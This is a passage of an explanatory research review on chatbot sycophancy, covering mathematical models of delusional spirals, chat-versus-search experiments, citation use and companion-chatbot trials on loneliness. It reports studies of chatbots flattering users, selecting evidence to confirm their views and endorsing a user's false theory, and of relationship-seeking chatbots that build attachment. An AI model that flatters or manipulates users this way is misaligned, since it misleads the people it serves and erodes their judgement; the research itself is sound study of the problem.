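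The effects on trust were also small, at most 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right, so a modest benefit is still possible. But the experiment makes it hard to believe that a banner could protect people nearly as well as the model's warning protects its ideal user.

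Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. The warnings didn't reduce people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and flattery may work through that feeling, which the model leaves out. People also tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are. The model's user turns her distrust into a precise discount on every reply, but someone who reads a banner doesn't know how large the discount should be and may decide that a given compliment was deserved.

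### How much impartial evidence would help

In the model, the user hears only from the chatbot. A calculation that isn't in the paper uses the paper's numbers to estimate what an outside source would add. It assumes the worst case for a truthful chatbot, in which the chatbot always flatters and the user always voices the false view.

Each misleading item moves her one step towards error, and each of the rest moves her one step back towards the truth. Since 64% of the chatbot's sycophantic items mislead her and 36% don't, they move her towards error by an average of 0.28 steps per item. Impartial items mislead her 40% of the time, so they move her towards the truth by an average of 0.20 steps. If she gets one impartial item after each sycophantic one, the average is (0.28 − 0.20) / 2, or 0.04 steps towards error per item.

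| What she hears | Average drift per item | Items needed to reach 99% at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sycophantic chatbot | 0.28 towards error | About 43 |
| One impartial item per sycophantic item | 0.04 towards error | About 300 |
| Two impartial items per sycophantic item | 0.04 towards the truth | Never, on average |

A modest amount of outside evidence therefore makes a large difference, even if the chatbot doesn't improve. It doesn't guarantee safety, because luck alone can easily move her ten steps in either direction over 100 items. But the assumption that she always voices the false view is pessimistic. A user who learned something from the impartial items would sometimes voice the true view, and the chatbot would then flatter that view instead.

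The calculation also assumes that she gives the outside evidence full weight. If she gives it only half weight, the drift towards error rises from 0.04 to 0.09 steps per item. A chatbot that discredits outside sources can therefore undo part of the benefit of outside evidence. The outside items must also come from someone who didn't choose them to suit her.

### What the model leaves out

The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* points out that a yes-or-no question and an ideal reasoner are far from real use, and that the frequency of real spirals is unknown. The result also depends on the even starting odds, but hardly anyone should start out undecided about whether they have broken modern encryption. A user who starts at the 1-to-1,000 odds used earlier would need 29 net misleading items instead of 12 to become 99% sure.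 Chandra and colleagues likewise find that stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals.

They describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is reasonable for the warned user but less so for the unaware one, who reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial, because a stubborn person who thinks chatbots are unreliable would be safer than she is.

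#### The sycophancy rate

Chandra and colleagues estimate from the SycEval benchmark that real sycophancy rates are between 50% and 70%. That range fits only the benchmark's broad measure of sycophantic behaviour, which Batista and Griffiths put at 58.2% of cases. Models gave up a correct answer in roughly 15% of cases. Neither figure measures quite the same thing as the rate in the mathematical model, which is the chance that a chatbot will choose its evidence to please the user. If the real rate is nearer 15% than 60%, the unaware user's risk is much lower than the most striking results suggest.

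The sycophancy rate is also unlikely to stay fixed during a conversation. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that, as simulated conversations continued, every model's stated assumptions shifted further towards a user who wanted emotional support and company and who knew more than the model did. A user's phrasing may matter as well. In *Ask don't tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues ran controlled experiments on how the framing of a message affects sycophancy, and the title advises asking questions rather than making statements. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, the rate stays the same throughout the conversation for a user who states her opinion in every round.

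*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) summarises a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, so spirals develop faster. The chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model also has no memory of what it said before, so the model leaves out the self-consistency that Mehta and colleagues found to be strong in the chat logs.

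#### The reason for agreeing

The simulated sycophant picks whatever will strengthen the user's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that real models often defer to false claims for a different reason. Models revise their answers when given new information, which is generally useful, but they give a user's bare assertion too much weight. The researchers found that models also change their answers when the information comes from an outside source, and that they still defer to users when there is no approval to gain. Some of the same internal components support both kinds of revision.

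If this is right, reducing sycophancy could have a downside for an isolated user. ChatGPT finally stopped endorsing Brooks's theory after he passed on Gemini's objections. A model trained to give less weight to whatever a user brings into the conversation might also have given less weight to those objections. Shapira and colleagues therefore recommend measuring useful updating alongside sycophancy.

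#### Tipping points and resets

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) use related mathematics in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* to study how someone could escape a spiral. They treat belief as a quantity that changes continuously. The strength of the feedback between chatbot and user is the chatbot's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's fondness for flattery. The user's own tendency to return to a settled view works against this feedback. When the feedback is weak, an evenly balanced user drifts back to being undecided. Above a critical strength, she moves towards one of two extremes and stays there unless strong and genuine outside evidence pushes her out. True sources that the chatbot has chosen to fit her opinion only strengthen the feedback.

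The researchers also suggest starting several fresh conversations, leaning a slightly different way in each, and checking whether the chatbot's evidence shifts to match. This test is much like the precaution described after Brooks's conversations with Gemini. It doesn't depend on the equations, so it can be used even though nobody has measured the critical strength in a real person.

*Playing games with knowledge* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) adds a monitor for rapidly growing certainty to Chandra and colleagues' simulation. Without the monitor, 53.6% of simulated users became more than 90% sure of their suspicion within 50 turns. That fell to 16.6% when the monitor moved their beliefs partway back towards uncertainty, and to 9.0% when it could also restore an earlier, less certain belief. A stricter version prevented every spiral, but only by keeping users close to 50% certainty, so they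 also learned nothing.

That last result is a useful warning for designers of safeguards, because a low rate of false beliefs isn't a success if people can't form true ones. The successful versions are harder to apply because their monitor edits the simulated user's beliefs directly, and a chatbot can't reset a real person's beliefs to an earlier state. It could raise objections or remind her of her earlier doubts, but the simulation assumes that she would then change her mind.

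#### Other people

In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues criticise earlier models for leaving out everyone except the user and the chatbot. They simulate a social network in which people influence their neighbours, and add a few well-connected "teachers" who learn the truth. The teachers move the network's average belief out of the delusional state. This isn't very surprising, since they are designed to move steadily towards the truth and ignore everyone else's opinion. Isolated users, who most need the teachers' help, would also benefit least, because they have few connections through which a teacher could reach them.

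Konigsberg considers influence in the opposite direction, from the user to a friend. After 50 rounds with a chatbot that can invent evidence, the user talks for ten rounds with the friend, who assumes she is an ordinary honest source. At a sycophancy rate of 80%, the friend's average belief in the truth is 9.8 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Warning the user only reduces this gap to 9.4 points. Limiting the chatbot to facts helps much more, cutting the gap for an unaware user from 11.4 points to 1.6 at a sycophancy rate of 100%.

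Konigsberg concludes that warned users protect themselves but still pass on the chatbot's bias, because their moderate opinions don't arouse suspicion. The simulation doesn't really support that explanation, since the friend never tries to judge whether the user is reliable. A simpler explanation is that a warned user who distrusts her chatbot stays undecided and has little accurate information to pass on, while a user with an impartial chatbot learns the right answer and can share it. Much of the gap between their friends would then come from missing knowledge rather than from a false belief.

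## Search experiments: whether chat answers with sources narrow what people see

Researchers studied closed circles of opinion on social media long before chatbots became popular. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about online "echo chambers", and the writer Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the narrow selection that a personalised feed shows each user. Many studies use the two terms interchangeably so, unlike Nguyen, they don't distinguish missing views from discredited ones.

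### The dispute over social media

Most of the evidence for echo chambers comes from records of what people like, share and follow. *Dealing with digital misinformation* uses such records to argue that Italian and American Facebook users formed echo chambers. *Recursive patterns in online echo chambers* examines fans of science pages and fans of conspiracy pages, and finds a link between how actively they liked their own side's pages and how many of their friends liked the same pages.

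Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 studies and found that whether a study detects echo chambers depends heavily on its method. Studies of who connects with whom on a platform often find them, while surveys and other studies of everything people read and watch tend not to. Both can be right, because a man who likes only conspiracy pages on Facebook may still watch the evening news with a sceptical wife, and his Facebook records won't show it.

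The largest experiment on the question took place during the 2020 US election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues first measured what American adults saw on Facebook (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). The median user got 50.4% of content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from opposing ones. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. Politics and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

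The researchers then changed the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers for three months, from September 24 to December 23. Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources further down, including posts that had nothing to do with politics. The volunteers' feeds changed substantially:

| Source of content | Unchanged feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither like-minded nor opposing | 25.6% | 35.9% |
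| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |

The changed feed had no detectable effect on the eight attitude measures that Nyhan and colleagues had chosen in advance, which included hostility towards the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. When people with the changed feed did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to react to it or comment on it.

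This is strong evidence against the idea that a moderately more varied feed would soon make people less polarised. It doesn't show that like-minded content is harmless. The volunteers had already used Facebook for years, and adding such content might have a larger effect than removing it. They also had friends, television and other websites, so Facebook supplied only a small part of their information. An isolated user depends far more on the chatbot. A chatbot can also answer questions about the user's own idea, which a feed can't do.

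### Web search against chat search

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two early experiments on searching by chat, using a 2023 version of GPT-4. In the first, 115 Americans each researched one of three disputed topics: universal health care, federal money for sanctuary cities, or student debt relief. Each person made at least three searches and then wrote a short essay. One group used a conventional search engine that listed articles, another used a chatbot, and a third used the same chatbot with links to sources in its answers.

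All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the proposal, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The chatbot also had instructions to stay neutral. Any difference should therefore come from how people used the systems, not from a slanted collection.

The researchers measured how far each person's queries leaned towards their existing opinion by subtracting the share that opposed it from the share that favoured it. They scored the sentences of the essays the same way. Afterwards, everyone rated two new articles, one on each side, on five-point scales.

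| Measure | Web search | Chat | Chat with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards own view | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Lean of essay towards own view | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Shift towards a stronger version of own view | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Extra trust in the article on own side | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Chat users asked more one-sided questions than web searchers and later more strongly favoured the article that supported their own view. But their opinions hardly changed, and their essays were no more one-sided. They made about three and a half queries each, so a lean of 15% amounts to only about half a query per person.

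The references gave people a way to check the chatbot's answers but made no detectable difference to their queries, opinions or essays. Only the chatbot with references produced a significantly larger gap in trust than web search, but the two chatbots' results were so close that this is hardly evidence that the links did harm.

Web searchers also favored their own views, clicking on an average of 4.48 articles that supported them and 3.28 that opposed them. They made part of this selection after the search, when they chose what to open from a list that showed both sides. A chat user makes more of the selection while typing the question and may never see what a question from the opposing view would have brought up. Sharma and colleagues suggest that conversation encourages this, because people write to a chatbot in fuller and more opinionated sentences. One participant began a question about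 student debt by calling American colleges "disgusting overpriced and greedy".

#### A chatbot that takes sides

The second experiment added chatbots that agreed or disagreed with the user. These chatbots had biased instructions and drew only on neutral documents and documents from one side. Of the 223 participants, 148 were new and 75 were the chat users from the first experiment, who served as the neutral group.

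| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of queries towards own view | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Lean of essay towards own view | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Shift towards a stronger version of own view | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |

People's questions became nearly three times as one-sided with the agreeing chatbot, which resembles the loop in the chat logs. The disagreeing chatbot left their questions about as one-sided as before. It may have made the essays more balanced, though the difference from the neutral chatbot was borderline.

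The participants also judged whether their chatbot was biased. They rated the disagreeing chatbot as clearly more hostile to their view than the neutral one, but the difference between the agreeing and neutral chatbots was too small to distinguish from chance. This is a problem for safeguards that rely on users to notice flattery, because users can mistake an agreeing chatbot for a neutral one. The neutral group took part in a separate experiment, so the comparison is less reliable than if all participants had been randomly assigned within one experiment.

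### The narrow search effect

A chatbot may give a one-sided answer just by answering the question as asked, even if it doesn't flatter the user. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) describes how this happens. People phrase a search to fit what they already believe, the system returns what is most relevant to that phrasing, and the results leave the belief much as it was. The paper's 21 studies included 9,906 people.

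When 768 people wrote a search term for each of six topics, the terms leaned only weakly toward their beliefs (correlations from 0.13 to 0.24). Most terms were neutral, and the share that leaned one way ranged from 9% on crime rates to 34% on the economic effects of coronavirus. The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of these people said they were looking for confirmation, so the slant is mostly unintentional.

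The results of a slanted search can change minds considerably. In one experiment, people were randomly assigned to search Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs differed by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations, depending on the topic. In another study, 52% of students who had looked up the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had looked up its risks.

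Answers from ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model, had a similar effect. On petrol prices, crime and nuclear energy, people who read answers to opposite queries differed by about half a standard deviation. The answers did acknowledge the other side, but evidently not enough to offset the slant of the question. The one on caffeine's benefits, for example, ended with a warning that too much causes insomnia and nervousness.

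#### What broadens a search

In a small study of 130 people, those who searched twice ended up no less attached to their original belief than those who searched once. A second query with the same slant is likely to return similar material. Asking people beforehand to imagine the results of the opposite search worked better, cutting the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

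Changing the answer required less of the user. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Without knowing it, half used a version instructed to give the most relevant answer, and half used one instructed to cover pros, cons and several perspectives in the same 250 words. Average belief was more positive with the broad version (3.98 against 3.40), and people found the two versions equally useful and relevant. This suggests that developers, who have often assumed that people want the narrowest relevant answer, could broaden answers without annoying users.

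It is less clear that the broad answers made people more accurate, because the study measured whether beliefs differed, not whether they were closer to the truth. Leung and Urminsky also chose topics on which most people are willing to change their minds, and they expect less effect where people hold strong political views. A user three weeks into a delusional spiral differs even more from someone mildly curious about caffeine.

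### When the user can't see what else exists

Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, tested a chat interface on a non-political question, what to do in New York on a free evening. In their experiment, 362 residents of New York and New Jersey searched about 4,000 Ticketmaster events. Some used menus with a search box, some used a chatbot that could recommend only events in the catalogue, and some had both. One participant in 20 won either cash or a ticket to their chosen event, which gave people a reason to choose carefully.

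| Measure | Menus | Chat only | Menus and chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event categories searched, out of three | 1.87 | 1.10 | 1.62 |
| Searches for things not in the catalogue | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.36 |
| Average value placed on the chosen event | $27.93 | $24.97 | $30.44 |
| Minutes spent searching | 2.75 | 3.57 | 2.91 |

A menu showed people that the catalogue contained music, sports, and arts and theatre, but chat users saw only an empty text box and had to guess what was available. One asked for food-related events, but there were none. People with no particular event in mind valued their choice about $16 less with chat alone than with menus. Those who already knew what they wanted did equally well with either.

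Chat users also spent over a third of their time writing messages and waiting for replies, compared with under 3% for menu users. Chat users were more likely to choose one of the first ten events they saw. Allu and Kagan suspect that the effort of prompting left them too tired to look further, although some may have seen nothing better lower down.

Allu and Kagan call the narrowing an echo chamber, though in Nguyen's terms it is a bubble. The narrowing didn't depend on which of three OpenAI models wrote the replies, from the older GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4. That comparison covers only the wording, since the same software retrieved the events each time. Choosing a concert is very different from forming a belief, and trying another category takes one click in a menu but a new message in chat. Still, the experiment shows a limit on what a better model can do for an isolated user, because someone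 who doesn't know that a rival explanation exists won't ask about it.

### How often people open the sources

In principle, citations are an easy remedy, because each one links to something the chatbot didn't write. But they only provide an outside check if the user opens them.

Google puts an AI summary with links above some of its search results, but people rarely click on those links. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after visiting a page with a summary (26%) than after visiting one without (16%).

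The summaries appeared more often for some kinds of query than others, but the differences remained after the researchers accounted for query wording and each person's habits. The study was observational, so the summaries may not have caused the differences. Many of these people presumably wanted a quick fact and didn't need a source. The layout also matters, since a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

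Chatbots' links seem to get more attention, though still not much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine chatbots and asked them to judge whether each answer was accurate, which should have encouraged checking. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but they held the cursor over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from chatbots with poorer sources. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but people outside a laboratory have less reason to check.

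### Trust without checking

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust among people who mostly ignore them. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They saw zero, one or five citations. Some people got links relevant to the answer, and others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

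People trusted answers with citations more, and one citation raised trust about as much as five. They checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had any, where checking meant holding the cursor over a number to see a web address. Answers that people checked got lower ratings. Checking may create doubt, but it is at least as likely that people check when they are already doubtful. If so, the users most satisfied with an answer are the least likely to look at its sources.

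According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even with random citations, but the detailed results are more mixed. People trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. When they checked the random links, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no links (7.55 against 7.73 out of 10). People who check citations can therefore tell useless ones from good ones, at least when the useless ones are this obvious.

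The relevant links also supported the answers less than they appeared to. ChatGPT wrote its answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that matched it, so a wrong answer could easily have been linked to a page repeating the same mistake. These links were still part of the group of citations that raised trust.

#### Whether the source supports the claim

A chat answer can cite a real, reputable page that doesn't support its claim. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) notes that judging a citation therefore means comparing it with the individual claim. Sharma and colleagues cite an early audit of Bing Chat and similar systems that found frequent unsupported statements and inaccurate references. Those systems are now several generations old, so the audit is a poor guide to today's error rate.

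Ouyang and Narechania assessed the quality of the sources themselves, scoring 1,517 references from July 2025 on how current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective they were. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, and those of Hunyuan-TurboS, a Chinese model, averaged 11.65. References that didn't exist got the lowest marks for accuracy and relevance. A chatbot could score well on this scale and still misreport what its sources say.

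The number of links is also a poor guide to how varied the sources are. Claude gave exactly ten references every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Answers that cited sources averaged nine citations, but these were concentrated on some websites. Nine links may therefore come from far fewer than nine independent sources, and one system selected them all. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found an overlap of only about a quarter between the 100 websites Search GPT cited most often and those from ordinary Google Search. Running the same question through a conventional search engine is thus an easy way to reach different sources, though they don't necessarily disagree with the ones the AI cited.

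#### Whether citations prevent mistakes

Higher trust isn't harmful if the answer is right. For safety, sources need to help people reject wrong answers more often, and trust ratings don't measure whether they do. The checking rates suggest a limit on how much sources can help. If every wrong answer had a link that would expose the mistake, and people checked wrong answers as rarely as Ding and colleagues' participants checked answers in general, they would catch at most about one mistake in ten by using the links. At the 1% rate for Google's summaries, they would catch one in a hundred.

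The true figure could be higher, because people who suspect a mistake will check more often than this. But someone who has received weeks of agreement may suspect very little. Even if ChatGPT had linked a source for every claim about his theory, Brooks might not have known which links to open or how to judge the mathematics in them.

### Designs that show another view

Numbered links under an answer are of little use to a user who doesn't click them. They make the answer look checked, though the reader still has to check it. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked, so a preview that quotes the relevant passage would probably reach more people than a bare link. The preview would help them catch a misquoted source, but it wouldn't show them a source that disagrees, because the chatbot chose the passage to support its answer.

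People are more likely to see disagreement if it is part of the answer. The evidence comes from Leung and Urminsky's broad chatbot, which required no clicks. The search itself has to be balanced, since a closing caveat didn't undo the effect of a slanted question. Leung and Urminsky found that Microsoft's Bing sometimes broadened searches already, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did so inconsistently, and the narrow search effect persisted for caffeine. A "Search Broadly" button is a weaker option because users have to suspect that the first answer was narrow, though 84% of 101 people surveyed said they were interested in using one.

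A chatbot could also borrow from the menus in the events experiment and list the main competing explanations before it answers. A user with a chest pain or a new theory would then see options he wouldn't have thought to ask about. None of these experiments tested this for beliefs, but it seems more promising than having the chatbot argue against the user. People noticed when a chatbot did that, and it barely changed what they asked.

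Showing both sides can also mislead. Leung and Urminsky warn that a broader search may expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed. An even-handed list of pros and cons would have made Brooks's theory seem far more plausible than it was. He needed to hear that the theory had a low chance of being right, as Gemini eventually told him.

For an isolated user, it also matters how the system chooses the opposing source. If the chatbot picks it after processing weeks of conversation, it may choose a weak objection or introduce a good one dismissively. A safer design would run a separate search on a neutral version of the question, without the conversation or any stored memory, and put the strongest opposing source in the answer itself. The user would then see at least one piece of evidence chosen independently of the conversation, though they could still dismiss its author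 as jealous or closed-minded.

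## Companion chatbot trials: what happens to contact with other people

Friends and relatives catch some mistakes without being asked, which a link in a chatbot's answer can't do. Allan Brooks's brother, for example, noticed something was wrong just by visiting. If people who use chatbots heavily see less of their friends and relatives, they lose this check as well as the company.

Chatbots could increase or reduce people's contact with each other. A chatbot that speeds up someone's work may leave them more time for friends. It may also answer questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague or parent, and then they miss whatever else they would have talked about. Several teams have run randomised trials, some with companions and some with ordinary assistants, and the results depend heavily on what they compared.

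### How many people use chatbots for company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, as Gault reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have a strong in-person friendship.

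But friends can only question what they hear about. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in it than in some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

In a census-matched sample of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Of those users, 68% turned to a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and 5% to a product designed for companionship.

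*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar overlap between companion and assistant use among heavy users, some of whom confided in ChatGPT or used Replika as a writing assistant. Trials of assistants are therefore also relevant to companionship.

### Heavy use and loneliness

In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others. Gallup's researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness had led to the chatbot use, followed from it, or had some other cause. Most evidence linking heavy use with loneliness has this problem, including the best-known part of a trial by MIT and OpenAI.

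In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, during which the participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (open-ended, non-personal or personal), which made nine groups. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

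Only the comparisons among these nine groups are randomised, and they show very little. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that mode and topic made some difference, but the abstract of a revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. The earlier results are therefore a poor basis for choosing a voice or a topic.

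People who spent longer with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, socialise less, depend on it more and use it in more problematic ways. This is a correlation. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use the chatbot heavily, so heavy users may have differed from the start. A widower, for example, may already have fewer people to see and more time for a chatbot.

The coefficients were also small (−0.06 to 0.03), as Guingrich and Graziano point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks, but without a group that used no chatbot, the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change.

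Following the same people for longer can help show which change comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader, more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. The result from the broader measure seems more trustworthy, and it fits the idea that lonely people look for company.

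The same caution applies to a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* led by Yutong Zhang of Stanford. Its main finding, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), is that people who confided most in companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. People in trouble have more to confide, so this pattern could appear even if confiding helped them. The article nevertheless infers that confiding in a chatbot does people no good.

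### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano's own trial had the comparison group that the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 people who finished sent in screenshots to prove they had done the task.

The two groups didn't differ detectably in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. This is evidence against large harms, but with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more. It could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

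Replika users did want company more than the word-game players, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale after a week, compared with 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks but had disappeared by day 21. The earlier worry was that a companion could remove the discomfort that leads people to seek each other out. If Replika had done that, its users should have wanted less company than the word-game players, but after one and two weeks they wanted more. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

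People who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had a larger effect on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52) and tended to call that effect positive (a correlation of 0.71 by the last day). But seeing Replika as human-like had no detectable relationship with their scores on a separate social health questionnaire, which asked about things like friendships and belonging. They may have noticed a real benefit that the questionnaire didn't detect, or they may just have liked Replika and rated it generously on everything.

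People who most wanted company on the first day were the most likely to see the chatbot as human-like. How lonely they were that day made no detectable difference. If Nielsen and Osler are right that a chatbot's agreement reassures people because it feels like agreement from a person, those who most want company may also be the most easily reassured.

### A chatbot that tries to be a friend

Companies can choose how friendly to make a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the effect of friendliness by making five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold to warm. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version wrote as if it had personal experiences and wanted a continuing relationship, while the coldest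 was formal and distant.

The 2,028 adults from the survey each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some discussed emotional and personal topics, and others discussed British politics. The table compares people who talked to relationship-seeking versions with those who talked to relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot |
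|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling that the chatbot understood them | +10.3 points |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance |

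The friendlier chatbots produced more attachment without making people's social lives detectably better or worse. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the distant versions at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew.

Some participants (23%) came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a distant one, one more person would show this pattern. For people who also discussed emotional topics, they estimate one more for every 11.

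Attachment peaked at about half the maximum warmth, so a developer who wanted people to become attached wouldn't need to make a chatbot effusive. The median model released in 2025 was already a little over a quarter of the way up the same scale.

Emotional topics had a clearer effect on reliance, measured by asking people whether they acted on the chatbot's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, and the gap widened over the month. Their emotional health was also very slightly worse at the end, by 0.06 standard deviations.

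Everyone in this trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether even the distant versions replaced some human contact. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away tests more directly whether they replace other people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT history for messages sent from other devices.

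| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | Not quite |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | Not quite |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The extra contact didn't seem to displace work, and the gap in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the longer-break group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

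These effects are small. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.10 means that a random person from the longer-break group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The break had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Participants' explanations give some support to the idea that AI replaces other people. In 7.7% of the written answers, participants described asking someone for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a relative for a recipe or colleagues for ideas. In 18.8%, they said they had sought out more conversation generally. But 9.2% credited free time or fewer distractions from their devices, and two weeks without another absorbing app might have had the same effect. In 42.3% of the answers, participants reported little or no change.

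The result needs some caution because everyone knew how long their break was, and people who expect to become more sociable without AI may report that they did. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), probably in part because the one-day group could earn a bonus of only $5.71 for complying, compared with $80 for the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues allowed for the dropouts in a further analysis and got similar estimates. All participants had also said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample may have excluded the people most attached to it.

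Zhao and colleagues detected no link between hours of daily use and how much people benefited from stopping. If long daily use caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have benefited most. People with older accounts did benefit more, so habit may matter more than daily hours. Someone who has asked a chatbot about everything for two years may have lost the habit of asking other people.

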